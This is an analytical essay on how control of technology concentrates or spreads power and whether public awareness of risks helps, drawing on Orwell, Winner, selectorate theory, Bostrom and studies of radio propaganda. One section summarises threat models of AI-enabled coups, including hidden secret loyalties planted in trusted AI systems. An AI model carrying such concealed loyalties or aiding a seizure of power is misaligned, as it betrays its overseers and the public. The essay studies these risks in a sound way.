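# Technology as a source of power and the case for public awareness of technological risks

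## The argument and the terms it uses

A person, company or government that controls a powerful technology gains power over people who don't, and those people often bear part of the risk. For example, the owner of a chemical plant decides what goes into the tanks, and the families across the road live with the chance of a leak. Some writers conclude that the public has to know about technological risks, because otherwise nobody outside the plant, the laboratory or the ministry will press for safeguards. Some physicists made this argument about nuclear weapons after 1945, it returned in disputes over genetic engineering in the 1970s, and campaigners now make it about artificial intelligence (AI).

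The case for public awareness of technological risks mixes claims about who has power with claims about what people do with information, and good evidence for one claim is often no evidence for another.

### Power, awareness, concern and salience

*Power* here means the ability to get others to do or accept what they otherwise would not, or to determine which issues get decided. The first part of this definition is close to one that the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* presents Dahl's definition alongside Max Weber's older one, the probability that somebody can "carry out his own will despite resistance". The second part comes from Dahl's critics, who pointed out that people can also win by keeping an issue from coming up for decision. Influence over which issues people openly discuss and decide is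 called *agenda-setting*.

The landlord of a block of flats with an old gas boiler, for example, has power over his tenants. He can raise the rent, and most of them will pay rather than move. He can also leave the boiler off the agenda of the annual meeting, which he chairs. He is the boiler's *controller*, meaning the person, company or state that decides how to build a technology, how to use it and whom to keep it from. He chooses the model, how often it is serviced and when the heat comes on in October.

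A tenant has *awareness* of the risk if she knows that a faulty boiler can leak carbon monoxide, that the gas has no smell and that it kills. *Concern* is worry, and people can worry a lot while knowing little. A tenant may lie awake because the pipes clank, yet never have heard of carbon monoxide. *Salience* is how high people rank an issue against others when they vote or act. The tenants may all know and worry about the gas but still elect their committee on a promise about the rent.

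The salience of a problem can change even when the problem itself does not. Good Authority, a political science site for general readers, gives the example of a hot summer or a sudden flood that makes people worry less about crime or health care, though neither problem has eased. Salience is also hard to measure. Pollsters usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, compared the answers with those to a question about the most important *issue* and found them strikingly similar. Even the reworded question mostly measured how bad a problem looked at the time. When the economy is sound, people may care a great deal about it but hardly mention it. So when more people name a technology as the top problem, they may only think that it has become more dangerous, and it may affect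 how they vote no more than before.

### The argument in six steps

Set out in full, the case for public awareness goes like this:

1. A powerful technology gives power to whoever controls it.
2. Other people bear part of the risk.
3. The controllers hold much of the information about that risk, and they influence the political agenda.
4. Safeguards therefore stay too weak unless outsiders demand stronger ones.
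5. Outsiders can demand protection only from dangers they know about.
6. So somebody should make the public aware of the dangers.

Marc Wong makes a short version of the case in *Technology is Power*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. Wong asks readers to imagine that their next car is ten times more powerful than today's. He asks whether they would insist on much better safety features, driver training, traffic rules and insurance, and whether they would rely on carmakers, engineers, the government and poorly funded advocacy groups to provide them. He then asks readers to imagine that terrorists crash one of these cars into a building, or that a sudden breakthrough makes cars a thousand times more powerful.

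Societies already live with heavy, fast machines and fallible drivers, and Wong lists how they manage it:

- seat belts, air bags and other built-in safety features
- driver training and licences
- independent reviews of safety and reliability
- traffic rules, and police to enforce them
- insurance
- development and testing under controlled conditions
- guards against accidents and deliberate misuse
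- guards against large advances that bring large uncertainties
- safe attitudes, such as a dislike of road rage

He asks how many of these we adequately apply to social media, cyber security, AI, genetic engineering, nuclear weapons and robotics. His remedy is to educate technologists, companies, the press, politicians and the public.

Most of the six steps appear in Wong's post. He writes that companies often feel pressure to cut corners, that consumers cannot make informed choices without independent research, and that legislators need enough support from corporations and the public to pass useful rules. He says little about how controllers shape the agenda. He also remarks that leadership in safety is a selling point, which counts against the claim that safeguards stay weak without outside demand. A carmaker that can charge extra for air bags has a reason to fit them without public pressure.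 The strength of this incentive depends on who is at risk. Air bags protect the car's buyer, who has much less reason to pay for a bonnet that is safer for pedestrians. A biotechnology company's customers have even less reason to pay for the safety of strangers on another continent.

Cars also suit the argument because crashes happen every day, so police and insurers can count them and see fairly soon whether a new rule helps. There is no such record for a *catastrophic risk*, a chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or lasting damage to civilisation. Road safety is a decent guide to what safeguards one might want, but a poor guide to whether the public would ask for them before the first disaster, or to which of many possible disasters deserve publicity.

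### Adding power and concentrating it

Wong opens by claiming that technology gives power to consumers, companies and politicians alike. The claim that technology *adds* power is weaker than the claim that it *concentrates* power, which means shifting it towards fewer people or organisations relative to everyone else. Philosophers make a related distinction between power to do something and power over somebody. A car gives its owner the power to reach the next town, but it gives her no power over her neighbours if they have cars too.

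Suppose a company and a citizens' group can each read and answer 10 official documents a week. If new software raises both to 20, each can do more, but the balance between them stays the same. If the software instead raises the group to 20 and the company to 80, each can still do more than before, but the company's share of the total rises from half to four fifths. In this second case, it is true both that the software empowered everybody and that it concentrated power.

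In a separate comment, Wong comes closer to the stronger claim when he writes that technologies and politics will tend to produce inequality and conflict as long as money and power have an outsized influence in human affairs. He offers no evidence for this, and he attributes the problem to human affairs at least as much as to technology.

The difference matters because the six steps need more than added power. If consumers and politicians gain as much power as companies do, outsiders have the means to demand safeguards, and ignorance may be their main obstacle, so informing them would help a lot. If power shifts heavily to those who control the technology, outsiders may know all the risks and still fail to get safeguards. So the more a technology concentrates power, the more people need outside pressure on its controllers, and the less likely awareness alone is to supply it. How much a technology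 concentrates power depends on how control of it turns into power, and theories differ on that.

*Diffusion*, the spread of a capability to many users, including small groups, brings a different danger, such as the terrorist in the ten-times car. One obvious response is to restrict who may have such a car, but that gives more power to the people who keep theirs. A frightened public could push in either direction.

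### What evidence can and cannot show

| Claim | Evidence that can test it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a technology gives power | Theory; measurements of places or firms that got a technology before others | Whether a new technology will behave like the old ones |
| Others bear part of the risk | Accident records, medical data, expert estimates | The odds of a disaster that has never happened |
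| Controllers hold information and influence the agenda | Internal documents, testimony, histories of neglected issues | Whether silence came from pressure or from indifference |
| Safeguards stay too weak without outside demand | Comparisons of rules and safety spending with and without public pressure | How much safety is enough, which is partly a question of values |
| People demand only what they know about | Surveys; experiments with risk messages | Whether changed answers last or turn into votes |
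| Somebody should make the public aware | Campaign histories, statistics on opinion and policy, election results | What would have happened anyway; whether the good outweighs the harm |

Theory can show that a step in the argument might hold and under what assumptions, but not how often it does. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who reads a warning, so a clear difference between the answers of readers and non-readers is due to the warning. This is strong evidence about people's beliefs ten minutes later, but weak evidence about a government's decision three years later. Surveys measure what a whole population thinks at one moment, though small changes in wording can change the answers. Elections have real stakes, but each vote combines dozens of issues. Historians can trace a campaign from a scientist's letter to a minister's desk and can find out what the minister told his advisers,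 but they mostly write about campaigns that became famous, which may be unrepresentative.

The argument's final recommendation does not follow from the step before it, so it needs its own evidence. If people cannot demand what they have never heard of, awareness is necessary, but it may not be enough. Americans know about hurricanes and floods, yet they reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief and not for spending on preparedness, according to *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, a study whose abstract the economics blog Marginal Revolution carried in 2021. The study estimates that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 in future damage. Awareness of the hazard has plainly not been sufficient here, though more specific information could help, since voters may not know about the levee budget.

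Awareness can also do harm. Karnofsky (2023), in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, describes someone who wants a friend to worry about AI. This person starts with the easier point, that AI could be tremendously powerful, and plans to explain the danger of building it carelessly afterward. The friend takes in only the first point and sets out to help the right country build AI first. Karnofsky writes that he has seen something like this happen in several significant instances, but he declines to name them, so readers can't check how common it is.

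### The world without the campaign

An *awareness campaign* is an organised effort to make a wide public know of a risk, usually in order to change policy. To say what a campaign achieved, one has to know what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Suppose a campaign against a chemical plant begins in March and the government tightens the rules in September. The campaign may have caused the change, or a leak in February may have frightened both campaigners and ministers. It is also possible that the ministers had already made up their minds and that talk of new rules got the public interested. Karnofsky runs into the same difficulty when he imagines a world in which nobody had tried to raise awareness of AI risk. He pictures almost no awareness and no community working on the problem, though perhaps more time before dangerous AI arrives, and he judges that world worse on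 balance. He may well be right, but nobody can observe that world to check.

Researchers sometimes use a *natural experiment* as a substitute, in which chance or circumstance exposes some people or places to a cause and spares similar ones. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Scotland, which set a minimum price for alcohol in 2018 while England did not. If researchers only compared Scotland before and after the law, they would attribute to it the effects of everything else that changed in those years. Comparing the trends in alcohol-related deaths in Scotland and England removes the effects of whatever changed in both countries.

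The same subtraction could work for a campaign. Suppose support for a safety law rises from 40% to 55% in a town with a campaign, and from 40% to 50% in a similar town without one. The campaign gets credit for 5 of the 15 points. This holds only if support would have changed by the same amount in both towns without the campaign, and Craig, Katikireddi and colleagues (2017) warn in *Natural Experiments* that comparable places can be hard to find. Campaigners make it harder because they tend to go where people already care, a problem the paper calls selective exposure. It advises researchers to consider other explanations even when an effect is large and comes quickly.

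A good natural experiment therefore needs a cause that nobody chose in order to affect the outcome. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, used the other news that competes with disasters for television coverage. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the storm's victims got no relief from the U.S. government. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck India when there was less other news. The networks covered that storm, and two days later the U.S. ambassador declared it a disaster, which released relief.

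To see whether this was a pattern, Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Worse disasters get more coverage and more relief, so comparing disasters that made the news with those that did not would be misleading. They instead used two things that crowd disasters out of the news but are unrelated to need, the Olympic Games and the number of minutes that news programmes gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. When those stories took up 2.4 extra minutes, the chance of coverage fell by about 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by about 3. If busy news affects relief only by pushing disasters off the air, dividing 3 by 4 implies that coverage raises the chance of relief by roughly 75 percentage points. Their fuller estimate was 68 points, with a standard error of 25, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

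That large effect applies to borderline disasters, which would make the news on a quiet day but not on a busy one. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to bring relief whether or not the networks covered it. Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect of coverage across all disasters is unlikely to exceed 16 points.

This is about as clean as evidence on attention and policy gets, but it does not show that an informed public demanded anything. Citizens may have lobbied their representatives, but politicians may also have wanted good publicity, officials may have taken the coverage as a sign that voters cared, or the broadcasts may have made the disasters seem more important. Eisensee and Strömberg could not distinguish between these explanations. The decision was also easy. For nearly the whole period, a declaration let the head of the U.S. mission spend up to $25,000 immediately,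 and it is hard to think of anyone who would have opposed that. A company or an army would have strong reasons to oppose limits on its most valuable technology.

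## How control of a technology becomes power: the theory

How well a company or an army can resist limits on its technology depends partly on how much it still needs other people's work, taxes, votes or willingness to fight. People can refuse to give these things, and the threat of refusal protects them. Theorists have described at least five ways that control of a technology can weaken or bypass that protection. Others think the greater danger is a technology so cheap that nobody controls it.

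### Expensive weapons and cheap ones

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), George Orwell complained that the newspapers had printed many diagrams of protons and neutrons but had hardly asked how difficult the bomb was to make. He thought this was the most urgent question for the public because the answer would determine who could have the bomb.

Orwell argues that despotism tends to flourish when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. A farmer with a musket can do real damage to a soldier with a musket, so a government that wants the farmer's grain has some reason to make terms with him. But the farmer can't build a bomber, so once bombers decide wars, the government can take the grain without making terms. Orwell credits the musket with making the American and French revolutions possible, and says Boers, Bulgars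 and Abyssinians could fight for their independence because rifles were cheap and easy to smuggle. By his count, five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and only three in 1945.

He believed that the atomic bomb would carry this trend further because only three or four countries could make one. He thought that those with the bomb would most likely agree tacitly never to use it on one another and to threaten only people who could not retaliate.

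The rule has held up better between states than inside them. Eighty years later, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. But a government can't use an atomic bomb to break a strike in its own capital, and Britain, France and the United States have had nuclear weapons for decades and still hold elections. An expensive weapon gives a ruler power over his own citizens only if he can use it on them, as he can use tanks or armed drones. Cheap weapons don't reliably favor the weak either, since slave traders could buy muskets as easily as rebels could.

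### Technologies that need a chain of command

The American critic Lewis Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, focused more on how people organise themselves to run a technology. He distinguished two traditions that go back thousands of years. "Democratic technics" is small-scale production directed by the craftsman or farmer, which is relatively weak but durable. Even under a tyrant, he writes, workshops and farmyards kept some independence. "Authoritarian technics" began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings combined writing, mathematics and forced labour to create "human machines": the work army, the military army and the bureaucracy. These could carry out enormous projects, but they fell apart when a message failed to arrive, and the people in them sometimes disobeyed. Mumford thought that automation had removed the dependence on people who might disobey.

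Mumford also explains why the public would put up with this. Modern industry offers everyone food, transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that even the rich once lacked, on condition that people take what the system provides and ask for nothing else. He calls this a "magnificent bribe". If he is right, warnings may change little, because people can understand the bargain and still prefer the goods. But his claims are too broad to test easily. He also writes that the system traps its own managers, which leaves it unclear who holds the power he describes.

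The political theorist Langdon Winner made narrower claims in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He argued that some technologies require a particular kind of authority, or at least suit it. An atomic bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command so that junior soldiers can't decide when to use it. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, notes that Winner distinguishes social conditions a technology requires from those it is merely compatible with, and conditions inside the technology's workings from those outside. A nuclear reactor's control room probably needs a hierarchy, but that doesn't mean the country around it needs one. France is a democracy that gets most of its electricity from reactors.

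Winner also argued that designers can build a political decision into an object. His famous example is the 200 or so low overpasses across Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses directed much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s. According to Winner, Moses had the overpasses built too low for buses in order to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by bus, away from the beaches.

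Joerges found the evidence weak. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and Caro relied on interviews with two men, one an engineer who had worked for Moses. American park authorities kept buses and trucks off nearly all parkways anyway, raising the bridges would have cost a great deal, and Long Island already had other roads and a railway. An article from the Manhattan Institute adds that a bus company's timetable for the summer of 1937 listed several daily routes from Flushing to Jones Beach, the beach Moses cared about most.

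The Cornell professor Thomas Campanella later compared the heights of the bridges. According to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, he found the overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway substantially lower than those on the earlier parkways that had served as its model. The eastbound overpasses average 107.6 inches, just under nine feet. This makes Caro's story more likely than Joerges allowed, but low bridges are also cheaper to build, and measurements can't establish a motive. Moses's veto of a railway branch to Jones Beach is harder to explain by construction costs.

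Moses's motive matters more for his reputation than for the theory. A rule already kept buses off the parkways, but New York could have repealed it quickly, and the bridges would still have stopped the buses. In a follow-up, *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), Joerges denied that he had set out to disprove Winner's account. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) return to the bridges and analyse social media algorithms in similar terms. A company can change an algorithm much faster than a city can raise a bridge, but an algorithm is harder for outsiders to check.

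### Rulers who need fewer supporters

*Selectorate theory*, from political science, is a more exact counterpart to Mumford's point about disobedience. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a say in who rules. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support a ruler needs to stay in office. It may be millions of voters in a democracy, or a few hundred officers and police chiefs in a military dictatorship.

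Suppose a ruler has 1 billion a year to spend on keeping supporters. If he needs 100,000 of them, he can pay each one 10,000. If he needs only 1,000, he can pay each one 1 million. Now suppose he could instead spend the billion on clean water worth 20,000 to every inhabitant, supporters included. The 100,000 supporters would prefer the water, but the 1,000 would much rather have the cash. A ruler who needs few supporters therefore has a reason to neglect the water supply, even if he is no crueller than one who needs many.

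He may not even have to pay the full million. If a million people could serve as supporters and he needs only 1,000, he can easily replace anyone who complains. A supporter who backs a rival can't count on a place in the rival's coalition. Supporters therefore stay loyal for less, and the ruler keeps the difference.

A technology that lets a ruler manage with fewer people would change how he treats everybody else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a related argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Past coups needed soldiers who would obey and officials who would turn up for work the next morning, and some of these people refused. If AI systems could do their jobs, a small group might seize power without persuading many others. The authors worry about three routes to this:

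- a head of state or company openly deploys AI systems that are loyal only to him
- somebody hides a secret loyalty in systems that other people trust
- a few people have exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, hacking or weapons design

According to the summary of a podcast interview with Davidson, *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, he also argues from history that industrial nations needed educated and empowered citizens to stay competitive. This helped democracies to dominate, he argues, and advanced AI could reverse it. The Soviet Union complicates this account because it industrialised and educated its citizens without becoming a democracy.

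Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine base *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) on the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their people. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy and educated, but one funded by oil has less reason, because a small workforce can run the wells. Drago and Laine expect that AI able to do most jobs would weaken the same incentive for governments and companies in general.

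Both arguments depend on AI being able to take over the work, including repairing power stations and making chips. They also depend on whose orders the systems follow. Designers could make AI that refuses to help with a coup, as a conscientious officer might, and a coup is much harder if the other side has equally good systems. Norway, the usual exception to the resource curse, was a settled democracy before it found oil, and its citizens kept a say in how the government used the money. If AI works like oil in this respect, people have more power to demand safeguards while employers and governments still need their work than they will have afterwards.

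### Chokepoints in networks

A controller can also gain power over people who build and run most of a technology themselves. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019).

Linking 100 banks directly to one another to exchange payment messages takes 4,950 connections, while linking each bank to a central hub takes 100. The hub is cheaper, and each new bank joins it because the others are already there. A government with legal authority over the hub can watch the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect* after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every cell. It can also cut somebody off, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. In 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries most of the world's international payment messages, disconnected Iranian banks that were under European Union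 sanctions.

The government needs laws that let it give orders to the hub. Using this power also weakens it, because banks that lose access, or fear they will be next, have a reason to look for another route. China opened its own system for cross-border payments in 2015.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, see a similar problem in the market for information. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. An AI company can use the results of a newspaper's three-month investigation on the day they are published. Most of the value then goes to whoever can collect and process information on a large scale, and the people who produce it have less and less reason to continue. In the extreme case, Vincent and colleagues expect finance, information and market power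 to end up with very few actors or even one.

They propose that journalists, researchers and other producers bargain collectively over the use of their work, which would in effect give the producers a chokepoint of their own. This could work for future news, as long as AI companies need it and cannot get it elsewhere. It would give producers much less leverage over information that the companies have already copied.

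### Choosing which machines to build

The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson look at an earlier stage, when somebody decides which technology to develop. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that the people who make this decision tend to favour machines that benefit themselves, and that these people have unusual power to persuade everyone else that the machines are progress.

The economic half of the argument depends on the difference between average productivity, which is output per worker, and marginal productivity, which is the output one more worker would add. Suppose 100 workers in a warehouse pack 1,000 parcels an hour, or 10 each. One more worker would add 8, because the packing tables are getting crowded. An hour's wage equals what the company earns from 5 parcels, so it would gain by hiring her. Then the company installs a machine, and the same 100 workers turn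 out 2,000 parcels an hour, or 20 each. Because the machine does most of the packing, one more worker would now add only 2. Average productivity has doubled, but the company would lose money by hiring her, and it may do better with fewer workers than it already has.

A different machine might also raise output to 20 parcels per worker but raise an extra worker's contribution from 8 to 16. The company would then want more workers and might have to offer higher wages to get them. Output per worker is the same with both machines, so that measure alone cannot distinguish them. Workers can still gain from the first machine if cheaper packing brings in so many orders that the company has to expand, but this is not guaranteed.

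MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023) gives supermarket self-checkout as an example of what Acemoglu calls "so-so technologies". Self-checkout adds little to productivity but moves work to customers and wealth to shareholders. Acemoglu and Johnson would prefer technologies such as AI tools that let home health care workers do more for their patients. They suggest taxes that reward employment more than automation, and government support for a wider range of research, to push companies in that direction.

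The political half explains why companies might keep choosing the first kind of machine. Success with a technology brings its owners money and prestige, which get them the attention of politicians and journalists. They use that attention to promote their own idea of what to build next, and if that idea is adopted, they become even richer.

### The dispute over *Power and Progress*

The economics blogger Noah Smith rejects most of this in Noahpinion's *Book review*. Acemoglu and Johnson define power as the ability to achieve one's objectives, so if two people want the same loaf of bread, power determines who gets it. Smith objects that, under this definition, whoever gets the loaf must have had the power, so the word explains nothing. He also can't see why success in open debate belongs in the same category as slavery, especially when Acemoglu and Johnson admit that luck has a lot to do with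 which ideas spread.

In *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon*, Farrell (2024) replies that a cause can be real even when researchers struggle to isolate it. Smith has a large readership, so on average he will change more minds than a random online commenter. Some people are systematically more likely to get a hearing, and Farrell thinks it reasonable to call that an inequality of power. He reads "persuasion" in the book as a mixture of social influence and control over the agenda, which wealth and institutions distribute very unevenly.

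Smith is right about the loaf, but a definition like Dahl's fixes the problem, because under it a man who gets the last loaf because his neighbour overslept has no power over her. Farrell has the better case on persuasion, although it applies to anyone with a big audience, including people who campaign about technological risks. A reader commented on his essay that people tend to treat their own success in getting heard as proof of legitimacy and their opponents' success as proof of power.

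Smith's more damaging objection concerns the choice of technologies. Acemoglu and Johnson describe a "menu" from which companies can pick machines that replace workers or machines that give them new tasks. Smith could not find a case in their book where a union or government got a company to pick differently for the workers' benefit. The 1960s unions they praise bargained for training to help their members operate machines that employers had already chosen. Smith also doubts that anyone can predict a machine's effect on jobs. Leading experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists boomed. He would rather wait and correct the results, for instance with wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income.

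Barthold (2023), in *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*, a review for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, makes the same complaint about prediction. The book approves of Airbnb and condemns Kronos, a program that employers use to schedule staff. Barthold asks how software developers could have produced one without the other. He also denies that technology companies control the debate, arguing that they face a hostile press and many pressure groups. He adds that the people who would redirect technology are an elite too, and that earlier planners blocked the expansion of nuclear power.

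Farrell leaves the history and the research on automation to others, but he does answer Smith's plan to correct the results later. That plan assumes that workers will still have enough political influence to get their subsidy. If the technology has enriched its owners by then, and they have spent some of the money on lobbying, the workers may lose the vote on the subsidy. A commenter called Alex SL uses the same reasoning against Acemoglu and Johnson. He doubts that calls for more democracy and equality can change anything once a few companies have locked in their power, because those companies will resist both.

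Prediction seems to be the hardest problem for Acemoglu and Johnson. Governments have steered technology before, for example with the subsidies that helped make solar panels cheap, but in that case the target was easy to measure. Acemoglu and Johnson concede that the effects of digital technologies on wages are much harder to determine. The objection has less force against many safety rules, because a regulator doesn't have to forecast the labour market to reduce leaks from a chemical plant.

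### The danger from diffusion

All five mechanisms describe how a few people can gain power over others. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared instead that new technologies would let individuals or small groups cause destruction on a huge scale. *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, his 2000 essay for *Wired*, compares nuclear weapons with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities, which governments can guard, but Joy expected the newer technologies to require mainly knowledge. Some of their products could also copy themselves, so a single mistake or attack might keep spreading. He concluded that people should give up certain lines of research.

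The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody knows how to put a ball back. He imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to release nuclear energy, using an electric current, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have banned glass, and sooner or later people would have used the method to destroy cities.

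Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world can't reliably solve its largest cooperation problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly. Bostrom also sees a danger from powerful states, which some technologies would tempt to strike first.

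When enough people have a weapon, even a very peaceful population isn't safe, because the result depends on its most dangerous members. Suppose five governments have a weapon and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it in a given year. The probability that at least one uses it that year is about 0.5%. Now suppose a million people have the weapon and each is a thousand times less likely to use it, with an independent chance of 1 in a million. The probability that at least one uses it is then about 63%. Deterrence doesn't help much against somebody who wants to die or whom nobody can identify.

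The arithmetic holds only if everyone who has the recipe can carry it out. An attacker may need laboratory skills that no manual teaches, and he may fail or get caught. Defences can spread too, and a cheap pathogen is far less frightening if vaccines are cheap and fast. The argument is therefore much stronger for weapons that cost little and leave no time for defence, like the one in Bostrom's thought experiment, than for cheap technology in general.

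Bostrom's possible remedies include stronger global governance and preventive policing, which in the extreme could mean constant surveillance of everybody. He recognises that this could support a tyranny. Orwell had earlier thought that an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have plunged the world into barbarism, but might also have ended the centralised police state.

### When each danger is greater

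Whether concentration or diffusion is the greater danger depends mostly on what it takes to make, copy and resist the technology.

| Feature of the technology | Concentration is the greater danger when | Diffusion is the greater danger when |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | It takes rare materials, giant plants or billions of dollars | It takes a few skilled people and ordinary equipment |
| Copying | The owner can keep the designs and key parts to itself | Plans, files or samples spread easily |
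| Use | It replaces soldiers, officials or workers whose cooperation a ruler needed | It lets a small group do enormous harm without ruling anybody |
| Defence | Only a rival with the same technology could resist | Attack is much cheaper and faster than defence |
| Alternatives | Everyone depends on one hub or supplier | Users can easily go elsewhere |

An AI company may spend billions of dollars to develop a model that somebody else can copy for almost nothing. Some people expect that releasing models openly will spread power, but Vincent and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the best models may stay ahead of the open ones and a user may need a lot of capital to profit from an open model. A company can keep most of its economic power even when everybody has last year's model, because that power depends on being ahead of competitors, whereas the ability to do harm depends on reaching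 a certain level of capability. Last year's model may be good enough to help somebody make a dangerous virus, even if a better one exists.

As with Wong's ten-times car, keeping such a model from terrorists gives more power to the few who are still allowed to use it. When a handful of companies or governments control a technology, a worried public knows whom to press for safeguards. Publicity is riskier when the danger is a cheap recipe, because an attacker may learn what to look for from a warning detailed enough to persuade the public.

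## Measured cases of technology shifting power

Economists can most easily test whether a technology shifts power when some places have it and similar places don't. They have made such comparisons for radio, facial recognition and mobile phones. Some of these technologies strengthened rulers and others their opponents. German radio reduced the Nazi vote while the Weimar government controlled broadcasting, and increased it after the Nazis took control.

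### One radio network, two governments

Until 1929, German radio stations broadcast concerts, lectures and sport, but almost no politics. Then the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, added political news and speeches that favoured it and kept the Nazis and the Communists almost entirely off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations. Nazi politicians had spoken on the radio only four times in the previous ten years. In the five weeks before the election of 5 March 1933, they spoke 28 times, including 16 speeches by Hitler.

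*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares the Nazi vote in 958 districts over the five parliamentary elections from 1928 to March 1933, using each district's signal strength, calculated from the position and power of the transmitters. In 1930, when the Weimar government controlled the programmes, the Nazis gained fewer votes where people could receive radio. The paper estimates that without radio the party would have won 22.3% of the national vote instead of 18.2%. In March 1933 the effect reversed. The Nazis won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio. The difference of 2.9 points is about a quarter of their gain since the November 1932 election.

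The main weakness of the radio evidence is that engineers put the transmitters where they would reach the most people, so districts with good reception were more urban and better off. Adena and colleagues deal with this by following the same districts over time, and find that radio made no difference to votes cast before the political broadcasts began. But this doesn't rule out the effect of other changes in early 1933, when, in the same weeks, the Nazis arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings. If the terror won the Nazis more votes in towns with good reception, some of the effect attributed to radio was due to the terror.

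Control of the stations didn't guarantee that listeners would believe the broadcasts. Later in the 1930s, Nazi broadcasts led to more denunciations of Jews and more anti-Semitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*, but mainly in places with a long history of anti-Semitism. One measure of that history was whether townspeople had attacked Jews during the Black Death, nearly 600 years earlier. Where anti-Semitism had historically been low, the broadcasts reduced both denunciations and letters.

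### Radio and the genocide in Rwanda

Hutu extremists with close ties to the Rwandan government founded the radio station RTLM in 1993. During the 1994 genocide, the station called on Hutus to kill the Tutsi minority and made clear that the new government would not punish them.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how much RTLM, a radio station that called for genocide, increased participation in the violence in Rwanda. Hills can block a transmitter's signal to a village regardless of what the villagers think of their neighbours. The study compared 1,065 villages with others in the same commune, a local administrative area, and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. Courts later prosecuted more people for the violence in villages with better reception. The study attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to RTLM. Reception of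 another station, which didn't call for genocide, made no difference. The estimate includes about 22,000 extra people in militia violence, some 16,000 of whom took part because *neighbouring* villages had reception.

Radio reception and prosecutions are imperfect measures of who listened and who took part. *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning 2018) concentrates on the reception measure. The 1991 census found radios in 34% of households, but only about 20% of people had reception according to Yanagizawa-Drott's data. Some Rwandans may have listened away from home, since studies of Zambia and Kenya describe men carrying portable radios to the fields, and many Rwandan fields were on slopes, where the signal was better. Others heard the news secondhand. One militia member spent his mornings listening to a radio on the roof of his shop, then told people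 what he had heard. Danning also found that the reception figures did not help to predict prosecutions in villages he had left out of the calculation.

These objections weaken the 10% estimate more than the claim that RTLM had some effect. If people in villages with poor reception often heard the broadcasts anyway, a comparison between villages would tend to understate the station's effect. A small but real effect can also fail to improve predictions. But the effect was probably small compared with that of in-person recruitment. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators, and most had joined in after local people mobilised them.

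### Facial recognition in China

Unlike radio, which needs willing listeners, a camera works on people without their cooperation. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether facial-recognition AI helps Chinese local governments prevent unrest. They combined records of nearly 3 million government contracts with 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, drawn from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports.

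Beraja and colleagues first found that local police buy more of this technology in the three months after unrest. Simply comparing places with more and less AI is therefore useless, because those with the most AI are often those with the most unrest. The researchers used weather to get around this problem. When people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm or a clear day affects whether people in other cities protest too. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations. The researchers then tested whether weather that favours unrest leads to less of it where the police already have more AI.

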